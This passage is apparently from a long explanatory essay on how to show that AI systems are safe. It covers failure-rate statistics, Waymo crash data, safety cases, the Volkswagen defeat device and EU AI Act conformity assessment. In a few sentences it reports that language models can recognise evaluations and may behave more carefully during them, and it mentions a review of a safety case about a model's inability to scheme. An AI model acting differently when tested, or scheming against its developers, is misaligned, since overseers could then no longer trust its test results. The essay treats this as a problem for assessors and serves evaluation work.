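|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or a death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% fewer |

The first row is very strong evidence. By Kalra and Paddock's method, 180 crashes are enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%, and chance could not plausibly explain a gap of more than 800. Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), agrees that Waymo now drives enough miles for direct comparisons of crash rates. The second row also clearly shows a reduction, although three crashes are too few to tell whether its true size is nearer 85% or 99%.

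Deaths alone are harder to compare. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths in 271 million miles. Cars that were no safer would still have a 5% chance of causing none over that distance, and a single death would make the result inconclusive. The national rate is also the wrong comparison, since it includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo's comparison covers passenger cars on city streets. To learn whether the cars kill fewer people, one must either wait for a few billion more miles or infer it from the serious injuries. The inference is reasonable, because most things that prevent serious crashes also prevent fatal ones. It would fail if driverless cars had a rare, deadly fault that hardly ever caused lesser injuries.

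Waymo produced these figures about its own product, so an outside check is useful. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) examined the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and counted only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, close to Waymo's own figure, and a 68% reduction in all police-reportable crashes. The results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

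IIHS could not calculate a failure rate for Waymo's competitors because companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Even an honest crash count can't be turned into a failure rate without the distance driven.

Nearly all of this evidence came after deployment, from cars that were already carrying passengers and sharing the road with the public. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, with far fewer than 271 million driverless miles completed. The company describes the crash figures as a check made after the fact. To decide whether a new version is safe enough to release, it uses a safety case, which draws on other tests. Waymo's deployment has turned out well, but a rival that wants to launch next year can't use Waymo's miles as evidence that its own cars are safe.

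### Setting the number first

All these calculations need a target. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) complain that the major AI laws and frameworks require risk to be acceptable without stating a number, and they propose a two-stage certificate.

In the first stage, a public authority fixes the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs over which the system must meet it. Levy and Perl compare this rate to a speed limit, since a society that sets one accepts that some people will still die at legal speeds. Engineers can't calculate the right rate because it depends on how much harm people are willing to tolerate. In the second stage, the developer samples the system's behaviour across that range and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the acceptable rate. The tester doesn't need to see inside the model, and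 anyone with access to the system can repeat the test.

For the scan software, an authority might allow one missed bleed in 100 among adults on a listed set of scanners. The maker would then know that it must test the software on 300 bleeds without a miss, or on more if it misses some. Setting this limit before the test also prevents the maker from declaring whatever rate it gets acceptable. The brain-scan software that the FDA cleared in 2025 had to meet a threshold of this kind, though a modest one of 80%.

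The first stage is a good idea whatever one thinks of the second, which runs into trouble when the target is ambitious. Levy and Perl illustrate it with a camera system that brakes for pedestrians, using aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. They note that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a given target needs at 99% confidence. They do not carry out the calculation, which gives a discouragingly large number.

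Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent measurements that each lie between 0 and 1, such as a 1 for every failure and a 0 for every success. The chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by more than a margin m is at most e^(−2nm²). Setting this chance to 1% gives

n = ln(100) / (2m²).

If m is one in a billion, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer testing a thousand images a second would take about 73 million years to test that many.

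The simple bound requires far fewer trials. For 99% confidence it needs ln(100)/p trials without a failure, or about 4.6 × 10⁹, which the same computer could finish in under two months. The gap is large because Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for any failure rate, including rates near one half, where results vary widely. Results vary far less when failures are rare, but the inequality does not account for this. At this target, it would force developers to abandon every system. Levy and Perl acknowledge that it is conservative and could force developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

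Even the smaller number requires 4.6 billion different street scenes, all representative and all with known answers. The target is also a rate per hour, while the samples are images. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 an hour, so if one misread image could cause a failure, the permitted rate per image would be 36,000 times lower than the hourly rate.

Levy and Perl's tools, RoMA and gRoMA, avoid these numbers by making an assumption about how a model's confidence scores are distributed. RoMA starts from one image and makes many slightly altered copies, for example by adding glare or noise. A typical image model gives every possible answer a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score that any wrong answer receives on each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, RoMA can use their average and spread to calculate how often a wrong answer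 would cross a danger threshold, even if none did in the sample. gRoMA repeats this for many images and averages the results.

Fitting a normal curve to the scores can make a few thousand samples appear enough for an estimate that would otherwise need billions. But an event with a probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations from the mean, and a few thousand samples will rarely include anything beyond four. A statistical check can confirm that the scores look normal within the range of the data, but the certificate would depend on the shape of the curve outside that range.

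Even where there are data, the scores sometimes don't look normally distributed. When researchers tested language models on text with random typing errors, the scores often failed the normality check. Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds in such cases. They suggest narrowing the range of inputs until the scores pass, or testing every possible input, which is feasible only for small problems. They add that the estimates can still be accurate. In one such case, RoMA put the share of harmless alterations at 94.44%, and an exhaustive count gave 94.61%. The error of 0.17 percentage points is small compared with a failure rate of about one in twenty, but it is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

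A more basic problem for the hospital is that gRoMA doesn't measure how many bleeds the software misses. It examines only images that the model has classified correctly, and calculates how easily a disturbance would turn a right answer into a wrong one. If the software misses a thin bleed on a sharp scan, that scan never enters the calculation. The method could be useful for checking whether the software still works when patients move in the scanner, but the hospital has to count missed bleeds separately.

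### When the next patient is unlike the test

The analysis so far assumes that the trials are independent and representative. When they aren't, the calculated result is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the result alone.

Independence fails most easily when a tester counts the same evidence twice. Three scans of one patient's bleed provide little more evidence than one scan. The same is true of repeated questions to a language model, as *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates. In this test, Google researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. The researchers estimated that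 the same five models would get a whole group right, with four tries at each of the four variants, an average of 86% of the time.

Some drop is inevitable, because a model has sixteen chances to make an error. If a model with 97% accuracy made its errors independently, it would get all sixteen answers right only 61% of the time. The models did much better because their errors clustered on particular questions, some of which they got wrong on every try. If a tester ran 30 questions ten times each and counted them as 300 independent trials, the 3/n bound would therefore be far too low.

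The results on the variants are more worrying. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and the models together made 78 errors in 108 tries at it. They made only 11 errors in 324 tries on the other three variants combined, although the researchers had checked that all four posed the same kind of problem. Success on one case is thus weak evidence of success on a similar one, so a test needs many different bleeds, not a few typical ones.

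The percentages are a poor guide to performance in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues deliberately kept questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so the exam is harder for models than a random sample of easy questions would be. People also made mistakes, answering 91% of the original questions correctly. Similarly, a test set of notoriously difficult bleeds would make the software look worse than it is, while an archive of textbook bleeds, which is easier to assemble, would make it look better.

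Conditions can also change after a fair test. The hospital may buy a new scanner or begin to treat older patients with more scarring in the brain. Waymo's figures come from cities with little snow, and its comparison with human drivers excludes freeways. Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns* reports that the company suspended its freeway rides while it improved the software, and had paused its service in Atlanta after flash floods. Its excellent record on dry city streets could not have shown whether its cars were ready for freeways or floods. Waymo could recognise a flood and was right to pause, but a hospital may not notice that a routine scanner update has slightly changed the contrast of every image.

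Updates to the AI itself raise the same difficulty more often. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault may be. Strictly, the count of clean trials goes back to zero after every change. Levy and Perl would require the developer to test again after each material update, against the same failure rate and the same range of inputs. The maker of the scan software could do this in an afternoon by running the new version on its stored scans of bleeds. But if its developers study the bleeds that the old version missed and train the new version to catch them, a perfect score shows only that the new version can catch the bleeds in that set. The maker therefore needs either new scans or a set that its developers never see.

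Language models may recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that older software rarely had. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test material from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. Recognising a test is harmless by itself, but if a model is more careful when it detects one, it will fail less often in the test than in real use. A larger test of the same kind will then only make the tester more confident in the wrong failure rate.

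Even a product without a language model can behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A narrow image classifier like the scan software will normally give the same scan the same answer whether or not anyone is testing, unless somebody programs it to do otherwise. A general-purpose model that also reads the patient's notes would be more of a concern, since those notes could reveal that the patient is invented.

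The best protection is to make the test indistinguishable from real use. Before relying on the software, the hospital can run it on every incoming scan, hide the output from the doctors, and later compare it with the radiologists' final reports. The test then covers the hospital's own patients and scanners, and contains no cues a model could use to distinguish it from real use. But it takes a long time. A hospital with 1,000 suspected strokes a year would see about 110 bleeds, so a whole year without a miss would show only that the software misses fewer than about 3% of them.

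## How the two kinds of evidence differ and fit together

A hospital that cannot spend a year running the scan software silently may want to rely on the maker's disclosure sheet instead. That would be reasonable if meeting a transparency standard implied that a product was safe. The case against this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Conformance to a transparency standard is a property of a record.
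2. Safety is a property of a system's behaviour in use.
3. A true and complete record can describe a dangerous system.
4. Therefore, conformance does not entail safety.

Assessors check transparency conformance by comparing the maker's documents with a list of required entries. Suppose two companies sell identical software for reading scans, and one leaves the entry on unsuitable uses blank. Only the other company's product conforms, although both products give the same answer on every scan. Some standards also require features of the product itself, such as a log or a button that produces an explanation. But these features only generate more records, and a product that has them can still fail.

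The National Research Council discusses a 1993 accident at Warsaw airport that illustrates the second premise. An Airbus landed in heavy wind on a wet runway. Its software blocked reverse thrust until both main landing gears were compressed, which the designers took as the sign that the aircraft was on the ground. The aircraft skimmed along the water for nine seconds before reverse thrust came on, then overran the runway and hit an embankment. The software had met its specification, so checking it against that specification would not have revealed the fault, which lay in how the specification matched real landing conditions.

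For the third premise, suppose the performance entry on the scan software's sheet reads "found 240 of 400 bleeds (60%)". Every entry is true and none is missing, so the maker conforms, but the software misses two bleeds in five. One possible case like this is enough to show that conformance doesn't entail safety. The first two premises explain why such cases don't arise only by chance.

Transparency conformance can still be some evidence of safety. The National Research Council thought that a supplier's willingness to provide data, and the clarity of those data, strongly indicate its attitude to dependability. A maker that counts the bleeds its system misses, by type, is probably more careful than one that refuses to.

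An opaque system can also pass every test. Suppose a maker discloses nothing about its scan software, and the software catches all 3,000 bleeds in the hospital's test. The 3/n bound then puts the miss rate below about 1 in 1,000, and this calculation does not depend on how the software works. But without disclosure, the hospital cannot judge how far to rely on the result, because it does not know whether the maker trained the software on the same 3,000 scans or whether next month's version will be the same.

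### When the record includes test results

A defender of transparency standards can object that many of them require the maker to disclose test results, as the American rule on predictive tools in health records did until its repeal. These disclosures contain evidence about the system's behaviour, which seems to close the gap between the first two premises.

This objection matters, because a hospital that reads "60%" will not buy the software, and disclosure will have protected its patients. But the hospital has to decide for itself what score is acceptable, and disclosure doesn't protect a hospital where nobody can interpret the figure.

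If a transparency standard included a pass mark, such as a miss rate below 1%, conformance would be real evidence of safety, because the standard would then be a safety standard that also requires disclosure. The evidence would still be only as good as the test used to produce it.

A National Research Council committee made a similar argument in 2007 about standards that prescribe how to develop software. Aviation's DO-178, for example, requires an exacting form of test coverage for the most critical code. The committee warned that developers could follow such a standard and then declare their software dependable without any direct evidence about the product. It wanted developers to bear the burden of proof. They would state and justify a target for the product and show that the product meets it, using whatever methods they choose. The committee also found no scientific basis for inferring,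 as some certification schemes do, that software developed under their strictest procedures will fail less than once in a billion hours.

Aviation software has an excellent record, which makes it an awkward example for the committee. The committee acknowledged this and suggested that much of the benefit came from the safety culture that the standards encourage. It could not test that explanation, and it complained that evidence about software failures, development methods and certification schemes was scarce everywhere. But this scarcity supports its main conclusion, because if nobody knows how well a procedure predicts safe software, a certifier has to examine the product.

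The National Research Council still wanted disclosure. It argued that patients treated with a potentially lethal device should be able to read about its evaluation, just as they can read about a drug's side effects.

### An emotion reader that met the criteria

Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, asked what technical testing reveals that documents can leave out. They assessed RIOT, an art installation in which a webcam reads the viewer's emotions from their face and a film changes in response. EU law classes emotion recognition as high-risk. They used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, which is a detailed questionnaire on six aspects of trustworthiness, and covered two of them, reliability and fairness. Nobody maintained the original software any more, so they rebuilt its model from the published description and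 treated the copy as equivalent.

On paper, the model sorted faces into anger, fear, calm and surprise with about 54% accuracy, roughly twice what random guessing would achieve. When the researchers examined its outputs, they found an average confidence of about 27% and an entropy of 1.38. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its confidence over the possible answers. If the four confidences are p₁ to p₄, it is

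−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄).

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its confidence in one emotion, and ln 4, or about 1.386, when it gives each emotion 25%. The model's confidences were therefore close to uniform. Autischer and colleagues concluded that the model was not dependable and that the accuracy figure had hidden this.

They then designed a larger model, added a third collection of photographs, and labelled the faces by age, sex and race.

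| | Original design | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | about 1,700 | over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.88% | 68.19% |
| Average confidence | about 27% | 78.7% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | about −27 points | about +10.5 points |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The new model passed the 60% minimum for accuracy. Its accuracy differed by 3.56 percentage points between the sexes and by up to 7.85 between racial groups, which the researchers considered acceptable. For people over 70 it was 45.61%, compared with more than 68% for younger people. The researchers did not correct this gap because they could not find more photographs of old people, who were not the installation's main audience. They judged that the system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but said the gap would have to be fixed before the system could be certified for other uses.

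Low confidence is weak evidence that a model is unreliable. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. The original model was right about 54% of the time with 27% confidence, so it was badly calibrated, but this did not make its answers worse. A model can also be perfectly calibrated and still useless, for example if it guesses at random, is right 25% of the time, and always reports 25% confidence.

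The low 27% confidence may reflect the scale of the model's four output scores more than its uncertainty, if the researchers calculated it with softmax, the usual formula for converting scores into confidences. The original training method rewarded the model for the relative sizes of its scores and ignored their overall scale, but softmax depends heavily on scale. It turns scores of 0.1, 0, 0 and 0 into a top confidence of 27%, and scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 into one above 99.9%. The model picks the same emotion in both cases, and the training method treats them as equally good.

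The new model is closer to calibrated, but it is overconfident, with 79% confidence and 68% accuracy. This is more dangerous than underconfidence, because a doctor will probably check a scan when the software is unsure but may act on a confident mistake. If the emotion model is as confident about people over 70 as about everyone else, its confidence exceeds its accuracy for them by 33 points.

The experiment compares a thin test report with a fuller one rather than documents with tests, because someone had to test the model to obtain the figure of 54%. The researchers could make the most useful discovery, the poor accuracy for old people, only after they labelled the faces by age. They disclosed that result and the system still met the criteria, much as one would expect from the third premise. The researchers built, tested and assessed the system themselves, and they acknowledge that an independent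 assessment would have provided further validation. The two accuracy figures come from different sets of photographs, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

### Volkswagen's two modes

The discussion so far concerned honest people, but Volkswagen's diesel cars show what a dishonest maker can do even when a regulator demands both kinds of evidence. To sell a car in the United States, a maker needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). According to the facts Volkswagen admitted in its plea agreement with the Justice Department, a maker applying for one had to submit results from standard emissions tests, and to describe and justify every device that altered how the emissions controls worked.

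The tests used a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays still, and followed published speed patterns. Volkswagen's software recognised these patterns and kept the emissions controls fully working during tests. On the road it cut them back, and the cars emitted up to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. In 2012, parts of the exhaust system began to fail, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road. They made the software also check whether the steering wheel was being turned, since it stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed this update in customers' cars during maintenance, and its employees told regulators it was an improvement.

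Honest disclosure would have stopped the scheme, because the EPA refused to certify cars with such "defeat devices". Volkswagen's supervisors knew this, so employees described the emissions system to regulators in detail but left out the device. A duty to disclose can't stop a manufacturer willing to do this unless someone is able to look for omissions.

Inspecting the code could have revealed the defeat device. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues worked out that the software compared the distance driven since the engine started with upper and lower limits that matched known tests. A program they wrote to search for such paired comparisons found potential defeat devices in 406 of 926 engine software files. Technical documents called the function the "acoustic condition", so a reviewer who read only the labels might have thought it concerned engine noise.

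However, Contag and colleagues already knew what they were looking for. They also found a simpler, timer-based defeat device in a Fiat, which their program was not designed to detect. Engine software consists of rules that people wrote, but a neural network that had learned to recognise a test might contain no such rule for an inspector to find.

A road test exposed Volkswagen. Researchers at West Virginia University measured three diesel cars on real roads and reported in 2014 that two of them emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Regulators spent more than a year asking why, and Volkswagen gave them false explanations. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told them that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. The road test had shown that something was wrong, but the regulators learned the cause through disclosure. By then Volkswagen had been selling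 the cars for six years. The company later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The EPA also added screening for defeat devices to its checks.

Publishing the exact emissions test made it fair and repeatable, but also let Volkswagen write software that recognised it. A certifier of scan software can avoid this problem by publishing the acceptable failure rate and the kinds of scan in the test, while keeping the scans secret.

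### Joining the evidence in a safety case

The EPA received test results and descriptions, but nobody had to explain why good results on a dynamometer meant clean driving on the road. A safety case requires that explanation. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Many other industries have followed, and UN rules now require safety cases for driverless cars.

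Rasmus Adler and Michael Kläs described the structure in a 2022 article for KAN, a German body concerned with workplace safety standards. The maker starts with a claim, such as "this product is safe", and gives the premises that would make it true, for example that the electrical hazard is under control. Each premise then becomes a claim with its own premises, until the maker reaches claims that a test or document can support directly. This chain of reasoning is the argument. The maker also records the assumptions behind each step, for example that the user is experienced.

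A good case also includes rebuttals, which specialists call defeaters: reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording each one's reasoning, assumptions and severity. This record matters most when the maker dismisses a rebuttal, because it lets a reviewer check why.

For the scan software, the top claim might be that using it to reorder this hospital's queue keeps missed bleeds and delays within limits set by an authority. Part of the case would look like this:

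| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption | Rebuttal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses fewer than 1 bleed in 100 | 300 bleeds without a miss | The test scans resemble the hospital's | Only 30 of the bleeds were thin, so it could miss up to 10% of thin ones |
| A radiologist reads every scan before anyone gives the drug | Hospital records of who opened each scan, and when | Night staffing stays the same | Radiologists may look less carefully at unflagged scans |
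| The answer arrives within two minutes | Times logged on the hospital's network | The network is working | In an outage, staff may wait for an answer that never comes |
| The installed version is the one the maker tested | The maker's version records | The maker reports every update | An automatic update may replace it overnight |

The first claim depends on a test and the last on a record. If the record is wrong, the results on the 300 bleeds are evidence about a different version. The table also makes the rebuttals harder to ignore. The maker can't answer the first rebuttal by excluding thin bleeds from the operating conditions, because nobody knows which patients have them until someone reads the scan. It has to test on about 270 more thin bleeds or claim less. The hospital can deal with an outage more easily, by telling staff never to wait longer than two minutes.

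A safety case can set different limits for different failures. In an example from the National Research Council, a railway might tolerate a false "stop" signal once in 10,000 hours, but a false "go" only once in 100 million hours. The safety-case method does not supply these limits. Adler and Kläs point out that AMLAS, a widely available procedure for structuring the argument, leaves "sufficiently safe" undefined. Someone still has to set the acceptable failure rate, and Levy and Perl wanted a public authority to do it.

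Claims can also become false after approval. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, recommend attaching a warning indicator to a claim. For example, if a system that detects people misses someone in five successive video frames, engineers must investigate whether the safety case still holds. The hospital, with about 110 bleeds a year, might investigate after four misses in a year. If the true miss rate were 1%, chance would trigger a false alarm about one year in forty. But a rate of 3% would trigger the alarm in fewer than half of all years, so the indicator can't replace testing before use.

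### Paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that developers arguing for their own systems are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. The maker of the scan software could fill the last column of the table with rebuttals it knows how to answer and leave out thin bleeds.

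A safety case can also distract people from safety. A British Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, and the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* repeats the report's phrase "culture of paper safety", in which employees write elaborate arguments but do little to make the system safe.

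Nancy Leveson of MIT, the best-known critic, stated in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had suffered much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* questioned this claim. Offshore drilling is dangerous under any rules, so a meaningful comparison would have to be between similar operations under different rules.

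Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of the other objections because they rest on false premises, such as that makers write safety cases only after development ends, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Feakins and colleagues likewise reply that a proper safety case begins with development and continues until the system is retired, and that paper safety results from preparing the case badly.

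This defends safety cases as they should be, but developers of the most advanced AI models often fall short. Feakins and colleagues themselves criticise existing work on such models for relying on arguments, made after development, that a system is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many safety cases for AI don't state how independent or recent their evidence is, or what it covers.

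The most promising remedy for bias is a reviewer who gains nothing from approval. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a trial of this approach. Google DeepMind had argued that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. The outside reviewers found gaps that were important given the stakes of the decision, and attributed them to the state of the field rather than to one company.

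*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents, although most practitioners consider them effective. A safety case is more useful than a collection of documents because it gives reviewers specific claims to challenge. Volkswagen could have written a persuasive case for its diesel cars, but it would have had to include the assumption that they ran as cleanly on the road as on a dynamometer. A sceptical reviewer could have tested that assumption by measuring a car's emissions on the road.

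## What the EU AI Act requires before a high-risk system is sold

The EU's AI Act requires any company that wants to sell a high-risk system in Europe to collect much of the evidence that would go into a safety case, check it against a list of legal requirements, and sign a declaration that the system meets them. The Act calls this company the provider, and does not require it to write a safety case. Most of the duties do not apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

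### Which systems are high-risk

Some systems are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III to the Act lists these uses under eight headings: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment (including software that ranks job applicants), essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Unless its system profiles people, a provider may conclude that the system poses no significant risk and so is not high-risk, for instance because it only sorts incoming documents by type. The provider must then record its reasons and enter the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, shortened that entry but still requires it.

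Other systems are high-risk because they belong to a product that the EU already regulates. Article 6(1), reproduced in *Chapter III* by the Finnish law firm Hannes Snellman, sets two conditions. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by the laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a position paper from the association of Europe's medical device assessors, applies the same conditions to medical AI. The scan software meets both because it is itself a medical device, and the device rules require an independent body to assess software that informs treatment.

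The European Union also tightened the definition of a safety component. In a lift, software that detects a person in the doorway is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injuries. Software that only shortens waiting times is not, unless a fault in it could move the lift with the doors open. The Commission's draft guidelines, summarised in Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), should help with less obvious cases.

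A system can also be high-risk on both grounds. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients, which arguably covers software that moves urgent stroke scans up a queue. The amendment requires the provider of such a system to follow the procedure in the product law, but it doesn't settle which of the two starting dates applies.

The Act's duties apply directly to the products in Section A of Annex I, which include medical devices, toys and lifts. They apply to products in Section B, including aircraft and cars, only once the EU has written matching requirements into those sectors' own laws. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B.

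### What the provider has to do

The Act sets requirements for the system in Articles 9 to 15 and for its provider in Article 17. The table sorts these requirements by whether they concern the provider's process, the provider's disclosures, or the system's measured behaviour.

| Article | Duty | Kind | For the scan software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Identify and reduce risks; test against thresholds chosen in advance | Process, with some measured behaviour | List missed bleeds and late answers as risks, and choose a miss rate to test against |
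| 10, data | Use relevant, representative data with as few errors as possible | Process | Check that the scans cover the right patients and scanners |
| 11, technical documentation | Keep a file that demonstrates compliance | Disclosure to assessors and authorities | Describe the design and data, and include signed test reports |
| 12, record-keeping | Build in automatic logs | Disclosure, mostly after an incident | Log when the software read each scan and what it reported |
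| 13, transparency | Supply instructions that let users interpret the output | Disclosure to users | Tell the hospital what a flag means and how often it is wrong |
| 14, human oversight | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Process, though a trial with users could measure it | Let a radiologist disregard a flag |
| 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Reach an appropriate level of each | Measured behaviour | Count missed bleeds, including on blurred scans |
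| 17, quality management | Run the company by written procedures | Process | Set out how staff test updates and handle reported misses |

Only Article 15 is mainly about how the system behaves. Article 9 supports it by requiring tests before sale, and the results go into the technical file and the instructions.

Article 13 is the Act's main transparency standard. It requires each high-risk system to come with instructions that give its intended purpose, the accuracy users can expect and how the provider measured it, the circumstances that could lower that accuracy, and the known risks. Where appropriate, the instructions must also give the system's performance for particular groups of people. These requirements are close to the list of 31 facts that the US government required for tools inside health records and has just repealed, but the EU will enforce its requirements for every high-risk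 system.

The article also requires a system to be transparent enough for its users to interpret its output, which is probably a much weaker requirement than the inspectability Rudin wanted. A hospital can interpret "suspected bleed" correctly if it knows what the software is designed to detect and how often it is wrong, even if nobody can follow the calculation. The instructions need to cover the system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable", so a network that nobody can inspect can still comply.

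The disclosure sheet described earlier gave a true figure of 93% for software that missed half of all thin bleeds. Article 13 might not require the provider to disclose that weakness. Its provision on groups covers groups of people, not types of bleed. The provider would have to list thin bleeds as a circumstance that lowers accuracy only if it knew about the problem or could have foreseen it.

### Accuracy without a number

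The five paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 15* set requirements for high-risk systems without giving any numbers. The first requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's life. The second tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which cover how to measure accuracy but not how much is enough. The third requires the provider to state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The fourth requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, and the fifth requires them to resist outsiders who tamper with the training data or feed in deceptive inputs.

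Robustness here covers accidents, such as a patient who moves in the scanner, and cybersecurity covers attacks, such as a scan that someone has altered to hide a bleed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats both as resilience against disruptions to performance, and warns that recent findings in machine learning will make the provisions hard to apply. One way to measure this resilience is to use Levy and Perl's tools, which show how easily a disturbance turns a right answer into a wrong one. A provider would still have to decide how many wrong answers to accept.

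If one company's scan software finds 60% of bleeds and another's finds 99%, both can meet the third paragraph by printing their figure in the manual. Whether 60% is "appropriate" for reordering a queue is a matter of judgement, and an assessor who thinks it too low cannot cite a legal minimum.

Article 9 of the Act requires a provider to choose metrics and thresholds that suit the system's purpose before testing it. These thresholds resemble the product-specific target that the National Research Council wanted developers to justify and meet. Levy and Perl would put a public authority in charge of the target, but the Act leaves the threshold to the provider, and on some routes to market nobody else looks at it before the sale.

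Assessors may also turn a requirement about behaviour into one about paperwork. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes/no items on whether the provider has documented accuracy, error rates and limits, and whether it has completed and recorded robustness tests. The maker of the 60% software could truthfully answer yes to both.

### From the technical file to the CE mark

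A provider of applicant-ranking software can go through the whole procedure without leaving its own offices. Future of Life Institute's *Annex VI* reproduces this procedure, known as internal control. It runs as follows:

1. The provider checks that its quality management system meets Article 17.
2. It examines its own technical file and decides whether the system meets Articles 9 to 15.
3. It checks that the way it built the system, and its plan for post-market monitoring, match the file.
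4. It signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it legally responsible for the claim, and keeps the declaration and file for ten years.
5. It attaches the CE mark, the sign that a product meets the EU laws that apply to it.
6. It registers itself and the system in the EU database.

The database entry records that the system exists, but the provider doesn't need approval from authorities before it starts selling. Article 43(2), as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, applies internal control, with no independent assessor, to seven of the eight headings in Annex III.

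The eighth is biometrics, which includes software that reads emotions, such as the art installation that Autischer and colleagues assessed. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, if a provider of such software has followed harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, it can choose between internal control and a notified body, an independent assessor that a national authority has approved. Otherwise it must go to a notified body.

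The notified body that assesses the scan software as a medical device must also check it against Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act in the same assessment and examine the maker's quality management system. A small or medium-sized maker may supply its technical file on a simplified form, which the notified body must accept. If the software passes, the maker signs one declaration covering both the AI Act and medical device law, and adds the CE mark. The maker doesn't have to register under the AI Act unless the software also counts as a listed use.

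The notified body mainly reviews documents, but it can go further under the European Commission's *Annex 7*. It can get full access to the training and test data where it needs them for its work, and it can ask the maker for more evidence or tests. If the maker's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. As a last resort, it can examine the trained model.

| Example | Who assesses it | Does an outsider have to run it before sale? |
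|---|---|---|
| Applicant-ranking software | The provider | No |
| Emotion-reading software | The provider, if it has followed standards covering Articles 9 to 15; otherwise a notified body | Only if a notified body finds the provider's tests inadequate |
| Brain-scan software | A notified body for medical devices | Only if the body finds the maker's tests inadequate |
| A toy with an AI safety component | The manufacturer, if toy law allows it and standards cover every requirement; otherwise a notified body | Only if a notified body finds the tests inadequate |

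So in most cases nobody outside the company has to run the system. This is less of a problem for the scan software, because a notified body with access to the test scans could count the thin bleeds, see that there were only 30, and demand 270 more. The auditor who had only the disclosure sheet could not have done that. But the notified body has to think of looking for thin bleeds, and a well-written report gives it little reason to be dissatisfied.

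The amendment creates a narrow exception for high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or integrates into a very large online platform. If such a system needs a third-party assessment, the EU's AI Office becomes responsible for assessing and testing it before sale, but must delegate the work to notified bodies. The exception for systems built on a company's own model excludes medical devices and other regulated products, so it will mostly concern biometrics.

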